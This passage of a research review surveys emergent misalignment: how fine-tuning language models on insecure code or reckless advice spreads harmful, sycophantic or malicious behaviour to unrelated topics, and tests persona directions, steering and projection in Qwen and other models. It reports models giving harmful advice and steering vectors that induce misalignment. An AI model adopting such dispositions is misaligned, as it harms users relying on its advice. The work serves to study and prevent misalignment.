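Suppose a toy model has three weights, with g_code = (3, 1, 0) and g_harm = (0, 2, 1). The dot product is 2, so each step towards insecure code also makes the harmful answer slightly more probable, although only the second weight affects both. On the accumulation account, this shared weight is an accident of how the model stores its abilities. On the inference account, it is part of the model's representation of the author. The dot product is the same on both accounts, so finding an overlap does not favour either.

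Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found such an overlap. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matched secure ones with the gradients of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. Both models were already misaligned when the gradients were measured, so the fine-tuning may have caused part of the overlap.

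Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suggest where overlaps come from. In Nadaf's summary, training that strengthens one feature also strengthens features with similar directions, and features have similar directions if they occur together in pre-training text. Nadaf notes that they offer the derivation as an intuition and did not measure any gradients. Their account is closer to the inference account than it first appears, because things often occur together in text when the same kinds of people write about them.

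Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the shared weights directly. They estimated how much each weight contributed to responses from a model fine-tuned on bad advice. They then set the high-scoring weights to zero in the original model, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks, and fine-tuned it on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell in every condition, but the models still learned to give bad advice on the narrow subject. Removing weights identified from one subject, such as medicine, often also reduced the misalignment caused by another, such as finance. Removing random weights had no such effect.

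The spread therefore depends partly on weights that aren't needed for the narrow lesson. Those weights could be a general mechanism for giving bad answers or part of a representation of bad authors.

Nadaf identifies three points on which the accounts do disagree:

- whether the link between the narrow task and broad misalignment exists before fine-tuning starts
- whether broad misalignment still develops when researchers remove a particular set of directions during training
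- whether a fixed amount of bad data does more or less harm when it covers more subjects

On the third point, the inference account predicts more harm from bad advice on four subjects than from the same amount on one, because the wider range is better evidence of a bad adviser. Nadaf's experiments favour this account, though much of the change they measured also occurred after fine-tuning on harmless data.

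### How misalignment grows during training

If misalignment is a residue, it should build up as training continues. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps and found that misalignment appeared late, when the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code skill. In five of the seven training runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. They also found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it. They interpret this as the erosion of earlier safety training, but acknowledge that those models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning.

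The late onset is some evidence against a strict version of the inference account. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, five insecure examples were enough to make malice the most likely explanation. But DeepSeek-V3.1 had seen about 1,000 examples by step 8 and was still not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. A defender of the account could reply that feature #10 in GPT-4o became more active even when the proportion of bad data was too low to produce misaligned answers.

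Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between the narrow lesson and its spread. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured how often the trait appeared there and on other subjects. They converted the rates to probits, a scale on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a straight line:

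probit(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × probit(rate on the training subject)

Roughly the same line fitted models from different families, including Falcon Mamba, which has no attention heads. A line fitted to all but one model typically explained 94% of the variance in the remaining model's results for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. Low-rank updates and weight decay, two standard ways of limiting how much training can change the weights, barely altered the slope β. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the narrow lesson.

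This looks inconsistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models can learn most of the lesson before it spreads. The probit scale may account for some of the difference, because a rise from 93% to 99.9% is about as large on that scale as a rise from 50% to 93%.

A regular line fits the accumulation account, but a malicious character that became steadily more probable could also produce one. The slope's dependence on which layers the researchers trained is more informative. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself projects, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The character view can explain this if early layers determine who is speaking and late layers determine the wording, since training only the late layers would leave the speaker largely unchanged. However, sycophancy spread almost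 completely whichever layers they trained. If it were also a property of the speaker, training only the late layers should have limited its spread in the same way.

### Sensitivity to prompts

According to Nadaf, Wyse and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment as Prompt Sensitivity*, attribute emergent misalignment to two changes in how a fine-tuned model responds to the user. The model follows instructions more readily and is quicker to treat a question as hostile. They contrast this account with the persona explanation. The original models and those trained on secure code did not show this increased sensitivity, which suggests that the insecure code was responsible.

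On this account, a model might treat the message "I'm bored" as a request for something dangerous and comply. It should behave well if the prompt makes clear that the user wants good behaviour. A malicious character might also behave well in that case, but it might instead ignore the request or only pretend to comply.

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models that identified as Hitler 31% of the time without a system prompt. The rate rose to 69% with the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" and fell to zero with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The same models gave misaligned answers to general questions 11% of the time without a system prompt and between 3% and 19% of the time with various prompts, in no clear pattern. Greater obedience does not easily explain the rise to 69%, because a request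 to be funny is neither hostile nor a request to be Hitler.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) went further in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, adding one or more random tokens to the end of a question. They made 200 versions of each of eight questions and had a judge model score the answers for evil from 0 to 100. The spread in average score between versions of the same question ranged from 51.5 to 74.1 points, depending on the model. Random tokens contain no instruction and give no sign of the user's intentions, so these models were sensitive to much more than Wyse and colleagues' explanation requires.

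The character view is compatible with some prompt sensitivity, because a prompt can change which character the model plays, and a readiness to see hostility in ordinary questions could be a trait of that character. But a random token gives the model almost no information about who is speaking. If such a token can determine whether the answer is kind or cruel, the character is at least very unstable.

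### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. They tested this in 12 combinations of model and dataset, using six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and datasets of insecure code or bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports.

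Their test questions were 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, selected because another model could give an evil answer to them. They ran each prompt through the model before the harmful fine-tuning and calculated its distance from the training data:

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

Here h(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x, μ is the average activation over the training prompts, and cos is cosine similarity. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score its answers. Prompts closer to μ received answers that were more evil, with an average correlation of −0.73. The correlation was −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the closer prompts were not already much more likely to produce evil answers.

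The figure of −0.73 does not describe individual prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between prompts. If r is the correlation for individual prompts, and everything other than distance varies independently, the correlation for groups of 20 is about

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20)

An individual correlation of −0.23 would be enough to give −0.73, and distance would then explain only about 5% of the variation between prompts. The researchers also reported the layer with the best correlation, though the pattern appeared in many layers.

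Activations from before fine-tuning contain more information than this one distance captures. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used 150 measurements of each prompt's activation to predict how well aligned the model's answer would be after fine-tuning. These measurements explained between 20% and 50% of the variance in alignment across individual questions. Some of that may be because certain questions invite harmful answers from any model.

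Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two other ways of making a model evil: a system prompt telling it to be evil, and eight examples of evil answers placed before the question. This table gives the correlation between distance and evil answers on 2,000 unselected prompts:

| Model | Fine-tuned | Evil system prompt | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
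| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

Only fine-tuning gave a clearly negative correlation in all four models. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does not switch a model to a general evil persona. The results for the evil system prompt vary so much that their average, −0.08, doesn't describe any consistent behaviour well. In Olmo, the system prompt gave about the same correlation as fine-tuning.

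Two further experiments suggest that the effect depends on the kind of data. In the first, the researchers rewrote conversational training data as code without changing its content. For example, a reply in which the assistant said it liked out-of-tune recorder solos became a function that returned the same sentence. Training on the code produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than training on the conversations. Supporters of the character view can partly explain this result, since a strange sentence inside a function might be a test or a joke and reveals less about its author.

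The second experiment compared misalignment directions in Olmo. The directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. Projecting the medical model's own direction out of its activations reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while projecting out the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3%. If the same malicious character were behind both models, their directions would probably be more similar. However, feature #10 in GPT-4o responded to both insecure code and bad advice, so the result may depend on the model or on how researchers find the direction.

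Other studies also found that the result of fine-tuning depends on the training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads more evenly across subjects than across tasks. When tutoring in any subject, models trained to be bad tutors were much more misaligned than models trained to give bad critiques. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways.

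These results count against the idea that training changes a model's character completely and equally for every prompt. They fit better with a distribution over characters, because a prompt that resembles the training data could make the malicious character more probable. Similarity to the training data helps predict where a model will misbehave, but it does not explain why a model trained on insecure code answers a similar question with malice rather than with careless programming.

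### Why a general rule might be easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about everything or only about medicine, since both rules fit the training data. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that training favours the general rule because it is easier to learn.

"Easier" refers to measured properties of the two solutions, not effort. As Reddy and colleagues describe the findings, the general solution has a lower loss, so it fits the training examples better. It is also more stable and has more influence on the model's predictions on text like that used in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues summarise the comparison as one of efficiency and stability. One intuitive reason for the difference is that the narrow rule has an extra condition that the model must learn to check before every answer.

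Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. No run was substantially better aligned than another run with an equal or higher training loss. This supports the idea that ordinary training leads to the general solution, but changing the learning rate does nothing to discourage generalisation. Stronger interventions do produce narrower learning. Orgad and colleagues removed shared weights before training, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last few layers. A narrow solution therefore seems to be available, but ordinary training does not reach it.

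This explanation needs no character, since a model could have a general tendency to give harmful answers without attributing them to anyone. But it doesn't explain why that tendency is so easy to strengthen. On the character view, it is easy because the model learned to represent malicious people in pre-training and can reuse what it learned. Nadaf proposes combining the two explanations in this way. Data that points to an unusual author could help distinguish them. If ease of learning depends only on how simple a rule is, a simple rule should spread even when hardly anyone in the training text behaves that way. On the character view, it should spread less.

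### Damage to the ability to play characters

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful fine-tuning causes "persona-model collapse", which is damage to the mechanisms a model uses to represent characters and keep them distinct. Unlike the other explanations, this one assumes that models represent characters, but it does not require a malicious character to take over.

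They tested three versions each of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. In each role, it answered 30 questions about moral values ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

The first measure, *susceptibility*, is how much the average answer differs between characters. The second, *robustness*, is how consistently the model answers when it gets the same question in the same role. In symbols,

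S = average over questions of SD_p(m_pq)

R = 1 / (average over characters and questions of s_pq)

where m_pq is the mean of the ten answers that character p gives to question q, s_pq is their standard deviation, and SD_p is the standard deviation across characters.

Training on insecure code raised susceptibility by an average of 70% and reduced robustness by 75%. Training on secure code also reduced robustness, by 60%. Because robustness is the inverse of the typical variation, answers varied about four times as much as in the original models after insecure code, and about two and a half times as much after secure code. Much of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning in general. However, most of the answers that varied after secure code did so by a single point, while about half to three-quarters of those that varied after insecure code did so by two points or more.

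Answers also moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers originally, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. This makes the rise in susceptibility harder to interpret. If two characters whose average ratings were 2 and 3 now give 0 and 5, the standard deviation between them rises from 0.5 to 2.5. By this measure the characters have become easier to tell apart, though "collapse" would normally mean the opposite. The researchers interpret the change as a loss of nuance, with each character making all-or-nothing judgments.

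General damage to the models does not seem to explain the results. None of the four models had a detectable loss on MMLU, and GPT-4o made no mistakes when asked to look up a number in a table and reply in the same format. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's susceptibility rose by 88% after training on insecure code and by 1% after training on secure code.

The researchers also looked inside one of the Qwen models, Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and calculated how many dimensions the differences between characters effectively occupied:

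PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Each λ_i is the variance along one principal component. PR is 4 if four components share the variance equally, and 1 if one component has all of it. In the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than in the original model. The drop after fine-tuning on secure code was about 7 percentage points smaller. Averaged over all layers, the two fine-tuned versions differed by only about half a percentage point.

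Moving every character the same distance in a malicious direction would leave PR unchanged, so such a shift cannot explain the result. But the persona selection model predicts a change in which character the Assistant is, not a shift in every character, and that change could leave the tour guide as she was. The two views therefore differ most clearly in what they predict about the other roles. If fine-tuning only selects a new Assistant, the model should play those roles as well as before, and the questionnaire results suggest that it does not. The researchers accept that training could do both, making the Assistant more malicious and every character cruder and less consistent.

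## Who is speaking or how it is worded

Researchers usually compute a trait direction by comparing responses that contain different words, so the direction can mix who seems to be speaking with what the response recommends and how it sounds. The experiments on style modulation heads had the same problem.

Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the same text twice and changed only the description of its author. This is the most direct test so far of whether a language model represents a reckless speaker separately from a style of writing. Nadaf also tested whether the resulting directions affect the model's behaviour.

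### Reading the same words twice

The method works as follows.

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt, which asks for a direct and concise answer and mentions no speaker. Suppose the question is whether to put all one's savings into a single stock, and the model recommends spreading the money over several funds.
2. The model reads the question and this answer again, after a system prompt that describes "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance". It writes nothing this time. Nadaf supplies the answer token by token, a technique called teacher forcing, and averages the residual stream over the answer's tokens at each layer from 12 to 35.
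3. The model reads the same question and answer after a prompt that describes a careful and helpful writer, and Nadaf averages the residual stream in the same way.
4. Nadaf subtracts the careful average from the reckless one.

In symbols, at a given layer,

δ = h̄(answer | reckless writer) − h̄(answer | careful writer)

Nadaf checked that the answer's tokens were identical in every pair, so δ must come from the description the model read before the answer.

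Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Across 24 layers, this gave 288 difference vectors per domain. For each domain, Nadaf kept the four directions that best accounted for these vectors, which together define a four-dimensional subspace. Nadaf then reduced the 16 directions from all four domains to the eight that best represented them, called the shared core. The core captured 89% to 94% of each domain's subspace. If the four subspaces had nothing in common, eight directions would capture about half of each on average.

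Keeping the words the same does not completely remove the effect of style. A language model predicts the next token at each position, and after a description of a reckless writer it might give slang or exclamation marks a higher probability. That prediction would be part of its activations even if the answer contained neither. A sensible answer also fits a careful writer better than a reckless one, so δ might partly reflect a mismatch between the described writer and the text.

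To find out how much of the result was due to style, Nadaf used the same procedure with 12 pairs of writing styles, such as formal versus casual and terse versus florid. A third set of prompts varied the topic.

### How far persona and style overlap

To compare two four-dimensional subspaces, Nadaf used the four angles between them:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

The result is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. A floor and a wall, which have two dimensions instead of four, have an overlap of 0.5 because they share one line and are otherwise at right angles.

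The persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513 across the six pairs of domains, ranging from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of Qwen's 5,120-dimensional residual stream would have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the persona overlap was 657 times the level expected by chance.

That multiple is less impressive than it sounds, because a model's activations are concentrated in relatively few directions, so almost any two sets of real activations overlap more than random ones do. The topic subspaces had an overlap of 0.455, or 583 times chance, even though those prompts didn't describe a reckless or careful writer.

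The style subspaces overlapped even more, at 0.801. This figure measures only how much a contrast stays the same from one subject to another, so it doesn't establish that style is what the domains really share. Formal prose differs from casual prose in much the same way whether it is about medicine or code, while reckless medical advice and reckless code have less in common. Style subspaces could be identical in all four domains, and so have a perfect score, but still be perpendicular to every persona subspace.

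The more relevant comparison is between the shared core for persona and the shared core for style. Nadaf applied the same formula to the eight angles between them and got an overlap of 0.182, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The persona core's overlap with the topic core was 0.097. Nadaf had decided in advance to count persona as distinct only if the figure was below 0.30.

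Persona and style are still not independent. Their overlap of 0.182 is more than 100 times the roughly 0.0016 expected for random eight-dimensional subspaces. Nadaf attributes this to reckless authors also writing somewhat differently. Most of the overlap comes from one or two of the eight directions. The formula weights all eight equally, so if those one or two had the largest effect on behaviour, the figure would understate how much style matters.

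The result also depends on which styles went into the comparison. A style core built from sarcasm or menace might overlap more with a reckless persona than one built from contrasts such as formal versus casual. This is a serious possibility, since sarcasm features were among those that best produced misalignment in GPT-4o.

Using the word "persona" may also overstate the evidence. Both descriptions mention a writer, but they differ in the kind of guidance the writer gives. Given these descriptions, a model could represent "harmful guidance is likely here" without attributing the harm to anyone. Nadaf's comparison makes it unlikely that the shared core only controls ordinary register, but it does not distinguish a property of the speaker from a property of the advice.

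### Removing and adding the persona directions

A model can encode information that it never uses. To test whether Qwen used these directions, Nadaf extracted up to four of them at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and saved them before any fine-tuning. The main fine-tuning data was reckless financial advice. This table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to questions on other subjects:

| Intervention | No intervention | Random directions | Persona directions |
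|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting out during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Adding to the original model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.4% |
| Projecting out after fine-tuning | 27.9% | 28.2% | 17.7% |
| Blocking weight changes during fine-tuning | 26.7% | Not tested | 26.6% |

In the first experiment, Nadaf projected the persona directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, but not during testing. The 0.0% misalignment rate therefore reflects what the model had learned without these directions. This rate is based on 2,100 answers from three separately trained models. After a second pass through the training data, misalignment was 0.02% with the projection and 25.3% without it. The projection also worked when the training data was bad advice about extreme sports.

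Nadaf acknowledges a weakness in the random control. Four random directions out of 5,120 carry very little of the model's activity, and the persona directions carry much more. A fairer control would remove directions that carry as much activity as the persona directions. The style subspace was an obvious choice, but none of the training runs removed it. The experiments on behaviour therefore distinguish persona only from random directions, and only the geometric comparison distinguishes it from style.

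In the second experiment, Nadaf added the leading persona direction at each of the three layers to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. The added vector's length was a set fraction of the typical activation at that layer. Misalignment was 0.0% at a fraction of 0.10, 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30. At 0.30, 98% of answers were still coherent, but at 0.50 fewer than 5% were. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any strength up to 0.30.

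So the direction can produce more misalignment than the fine-tuning did. Nadaf obtained it from pairs of identical texts, which makes it hard to argue that steering merely copies the vocabulary of harmful responses.

Projecting the directions out after fine-tuning was much less effective, removing about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf's results do not show whether this is because the finished model has other ways to produce misaligned answers or because projecting out at three layers is too weak once training is over. The directions seem necessary for broad misalignment to form under this recipe, but they are not the only thing that sustains it.

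The last experiment restricted the weights rather than the activations. At each training step, Nadaf removed the part of the gradient that would have made the attention and MLP output matrices write along the persona directions. This had almost no effect on misalignment. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes some earlier signal, which the model's existing weights then convert into activity along these directions. That would fit the inference account, in which training uses a representation of the author that the model already has.

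### What else the projection removed

The projection during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on. The share of reckless answers to questions about the training subject was 90.2% without the projection and zero with it. Before the experiment, Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points on this drop.

One explanation is that reckless financial advice is itself an example of the disposition that the persona directions represent. Another is that the projection removed the model's ability to represent any character, good or bad. Nadaf had a test of whether a model can still write convincing villains, which could help distinguish these explanations, but did not run it on this model.

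The scoring also makes the loss hard to interpret. The same judge scored alignment from 0 to 100 for both measurements. An answer on another subject counted as misaligned if it scored below 30, and an answer about finance counted as reckless below 50, so anything that raised every alignment score would reduce both figures to zero. A model trained on good medical advice kept its narrow behaviour under the projection, but this is not very informative either, because a high alignment score counted as success in that case.

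The persona directions also overlap with the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues extracted (average cosine similarity 0.565), so the projection might have worked by changing the Assistant in some general way. To check this, Nadaf removed the part of the persona directions along the assistant direction and repeated the fine-tuning, and misalignment was still 0.0%.

This control covers one assistant direction, but the default character may depend on more than one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that misalignment fine-tuning suppressed assistant-identity features in four open models.

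### Similar tests in a larger model

Nadaf's results come from a single model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-32B. They found their main direction by comparing misaligned answers with aligned ones from models fine-tuned on insecure code. Those answers differ in wording, so this direction could capture more style than Nadaf's does.

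Drake and Eberstadt added the direction to models that had only pre-training in common with the model it came from. Misaligned answers rose to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. This effect is much smaller than Nadaf's. In the ordinary instruction-tuned model, the direction produced no misaligned answers out of 800. A standard persona vector for that model, added at the same strength, raised the rate to 11.5%. They suggest that their direction contains components specific to the insecure-code model, but they have not tested this.

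Projecting out a direction after training gave a clearer result. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction had no effect, and removing the direction from the insecure-code model or the standard persona vector didn't reduce misalignment either. If both kinds of training had brought out the same character through the same direction, removing the insecure-code direction should have reduced misalignment.

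The researchers therefore measured how similar the misalignment directions from four kinds of training data were. They first whitened the activation space, which means rescaling it so that directions in which activations vary a lot anyway would count for less. The finance and sports directions had a cosine similarity of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after. The highest similarity after whitening was 0.27, between code and medicine, and the other pairs fell between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeated training runs on insecure code gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation cannot explain the low figures.

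These numbers are not directly comparable with Nadaf's overlap of 0.513, which describes subspaces from a model not fine-tuned on harmful data. That figure also has no correction for the uneven spread of activations, which made a large difference here. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the misalignment persona is a partly shared subspace whose directions depend largely on the training data.

### Projecting out and steering away

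Drake and Eberstadt also projected their direction out during fine-tuning on insecure code. Of the model's coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction, and two repetitions gave similar results. The model still learned much of the insecure coding, with 8.0% of its coherent code insecure, compared with 10.4% for the control. So broad misalignment can decrease without the narrow skill disappearing. Insecure code may be easier to preserve than reckless advice because a programmer can write it without being reckless about anything else.

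Subtracting the direction during training had the opposite effect. Drake and Eberstadt trained models on bad medical advice while steering them away from the misalignment direction. Misalignment rose from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter version. Steering with random directions did not increase misalignment at either size.

Their explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose c is an activation's position along the direction, and c = 2 would fit the bad advice best. If steering subtracts 3, training can still reach 2 by raising c to 5 before the subtraction. When the steering stops, the position is 5, whereas ordinary training would have left it at 2. Projecting out the direction sets the position to zero whatever c is, so raising c would not improve the fit.

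This is further evidence that the direction helps the model fit harmful data. It is weaker evidence about what the direction represents, because training would compensate in the same way if a researcher suppressed a direction that was useful for controlling style.

A model can also learn to write insecure code without relying on the persona direction. LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. With LoRA, 3.4% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers were misaligned, but only 0.3% were when Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on the same code. The figure was 10.4% with the smallest LoRA matrices they tried and 1.3% with the largest.

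They think that a model with little room to change reuses the persona because doing so makes insecure code more probable with only a small change. A model with more room can learn the code separately. The larger matrices fitted the training data better, so the difference may also depend on how far training had gone. Training on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment with both methods, at rates between 21% and 29%. The comparison comes mainly from one model, and a single run on a coding version of that model gave a similar result.

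### The same code under a different request

Researchers can also hold the words fixed in the training data by using the same insecure code in two versions, one where the user requests it for a lesson and one where nobody requests it. The inference account predicts less misalignment from the requested version.

For 75 questions unrelated to code, Nadaf calculated how much the first training step on each of these two versions would increase the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. The unrequested version had the larger effect on 69% of the questions. The code was the same in both versions, so this difference must come from the surrounding request.

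However, the difference was small, about 8% of the average effect of the requested version. A training step on harmless chat had a larger effect than either. After full training, the models trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time, and those trained on the requested version did so 6% to 8% of the time, which is not what the first step would suggest. This result gives very little support to the inference account as a prediction of this model's behaviour.

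The larger Qwen model behaved more as that account predicts. Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. With this framing, misalignment after LoRA training fell from about 5% to zero in all three runs on the instruction-tuned model, and the shift along the persona direction almost disappeared. The share of the model's coherent code that was insecure also fell, from 28% to 10%. The framing may have changed what the code implied about its author, or it may only have taught the model to write insecure code when asked.

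### Depicting a bad author and acting like one

If a language model's tendency to give harmful advice is separate from its ability to write villains, it should be possible to remove the tendency without impairing the ability. Nadaf tested this in two ways.

The first experiment used eight directions along which the weights of three misaligned models had changed most consistently. These models had been trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Nadaf then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice while preventing its output matrices from changing along these directions.

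To measure depiction, Nadaf used 120 prompts that called for villain dialogue, explanations of malware or critiques of insecure code. Each had a competent response in character and an alternative of similar length that refused or went off track. The score was

m = log P(in-character response) − log P(alternative)

averaged over the prompts. It was 9.31 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.50 with the restriction. Converted to odds, the typical preference for the in-character response fell from about 11,000 to 1 to about 33 to 1. The model still favoured writing the villain, but much less strongly. Restricting eight random directions left the score at 9.56.

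The restriction had much less effect on the model's own misbehaviour. A similar score for misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, and the judge's misalignment rate fell from 22.6% to 20.9%. The restriction would therefore be a poor treatment for misalignment. These eight directions also differ from the persona directions in the reading experiment. Nadaf thinks the two sets belong to one structure, but has not measured their overlap.

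In the other experiment, Nadaf extracted one direction for acting badly and another for depicting bad behaviour. The first came from prompts that described the assistant as misaligned or aligned, and the second from prompts in which a helpful assistant quoted a villain or a neutral character. The two directions were almost perpendicular, and about 99% of the acting direction remained after Nadaf removed its overlap with the depicting direction.

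Nadaf then projected this remainder out of some of the original model's weights. The misalignment score fell by 0.23 and the depiction score by 0.46, a difference within the margin of error. If the remainder had been specific to acting badly, misalignment should have fallen more than depiction. Removing the main direction for depiction lowered the depiction score by 0.80 but the misalignment score by only 0.05. The two abilities may therefore share some mechanisms without being identical.

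The persona selection model would lead us to expect some sharing, because it treats the Assistant as another character that the language model writes. When the language model writes the poisoning countess, it could apply "this speaker is malicious" to her and not to the Assistant. Harmful fine-tuning could cause it to apply the same attribute to the Assistant. On this view, whether the model is depicting malice or acting on it depends on which speaker has the attribute. A model would need some way to keep track of that, and none of these experiments looked for one.

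But the shared machinery may not involve speakers. A villain's monologue and a harmful answer both require the model to give a high probability to text it would otherwise avoid. Both of Nadaf's scores rise when such text becomes more probable, so a general tendency to avoid it would lower both. The depiction test is especially open to this explanation because many of its alternatives were refusals.

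### Representation and disposition

Nadaf distinguishes two easily confused claims. A *representation claim* is that a model contains a direction whose value predicts some behaviour, and that manipulating this direction changes the behaviour. A *disposition claim* is that the model keeps a tendency in situations it was not trained on.

The original Qwen model had the persona directions, and adding one of them made it give misaligned answers, which supports a representation claim. Without steering, none of its 400 answers to eight test questions was misaligned, so it had no noticeable disposition to give them. After fine-tuning on financial advice, it gave misaligned answers on other subjects without steering, which supports a disposition claim. In the experiment that removed the persona directions during training, the disposition did not form, which connects it to the representation.

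Neither claim requires the model to represent an agent. A variable meaning "this writer is reckless" could predict harmful advice on every subject, and steering with it could increase such advice, even though the variable contained no beliefs or aims. A model could also carry harmful advice from finance to medicine through a general tendency that it did not represent as belonging to anyone. Nadaf interprets the model as having a compressed representation of who is writing, which is closer to an attribute of the speaker than to a particular person.

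The fixed-wording method could not have found much more than this, because the descriptions varied only recklessness. Researchers could instead vary what a character knows. They could have a model read the countess's line "Do finish it" after two descriptions of the scene, one in which she knows the wine is poisoned and one in which she does not. Her words and her malice would be the same in both, so any difference in the activations would have to come from the description of what she knows.

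## Where the directions come from

If trait directions form while a language model is trained on text about people and fictional characters, before it is trained to be an assistant, then assistant training probably reuses what the model learned from that text. The persona selection model predicts this, and the presence of the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o's base model fits the prediction. More recent experiments examined when such directions appear, which web pages activate them, and whether training on those pages makes a model misbehave.

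### Trait directions during pre-training

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its pre-training.

The usual method depends on a system prompt, which a model at this stage has not learned to follow. The researchers instead described a man called Alex in the third person and had the model continue a sentence about him, such as one in which he finds his neighbour's lost wallet. In one description Alex wants people to suffer and enjoys it, and in the opposite one he has strong ethics and likes to help. The researchers then filtered the continuations and computed the direction in the usual way.

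The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Directions may have existed earlier, when the model's writing was still too poor for the method to work. Steering for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering for humour barely worked even at the end of pre-training. The researchers think this is because malice is common and simple in online text, whereas humour takes more skill with language.

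The directions kept changing after they appeared. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction for the same trait at the end of pre-training, and the similarity rose steadily as training continued. The evil continuations changed too, with more of them showing harm done for pleasure.

Because the first directions appeared so early in training, they are unlikely to have represented agents with beliefs and aims. A model that has only just begun to write coherently probably can't track what a schemer knows that her victim doesn't. But it could have learned that some people do cruel things, or which words tend to appear together in descriptions of cruelty. Since the direction changes later in training, it could still become part of something more complex.

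### Steering the finished model

The researchers then added these vectors to OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the fully post-trained model. Even vectors from early checkpoints strengthened the traits, and vectors from later checkpoints generally had larger effects. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly a model expresses a persona but does not build the persona.

A direction taken from sentences about Alex changed the Assistant's behaviour, which is good evidence for part of the character view. Alex is not the narrator of those sentences, so the direction is unlikely to represent only the voice of a rude or threatening author. But a passage about a cruel man often has a dark tone as well as a cruel subject, and the direction could have carried either the tone or the subject into the Assistant's answers.

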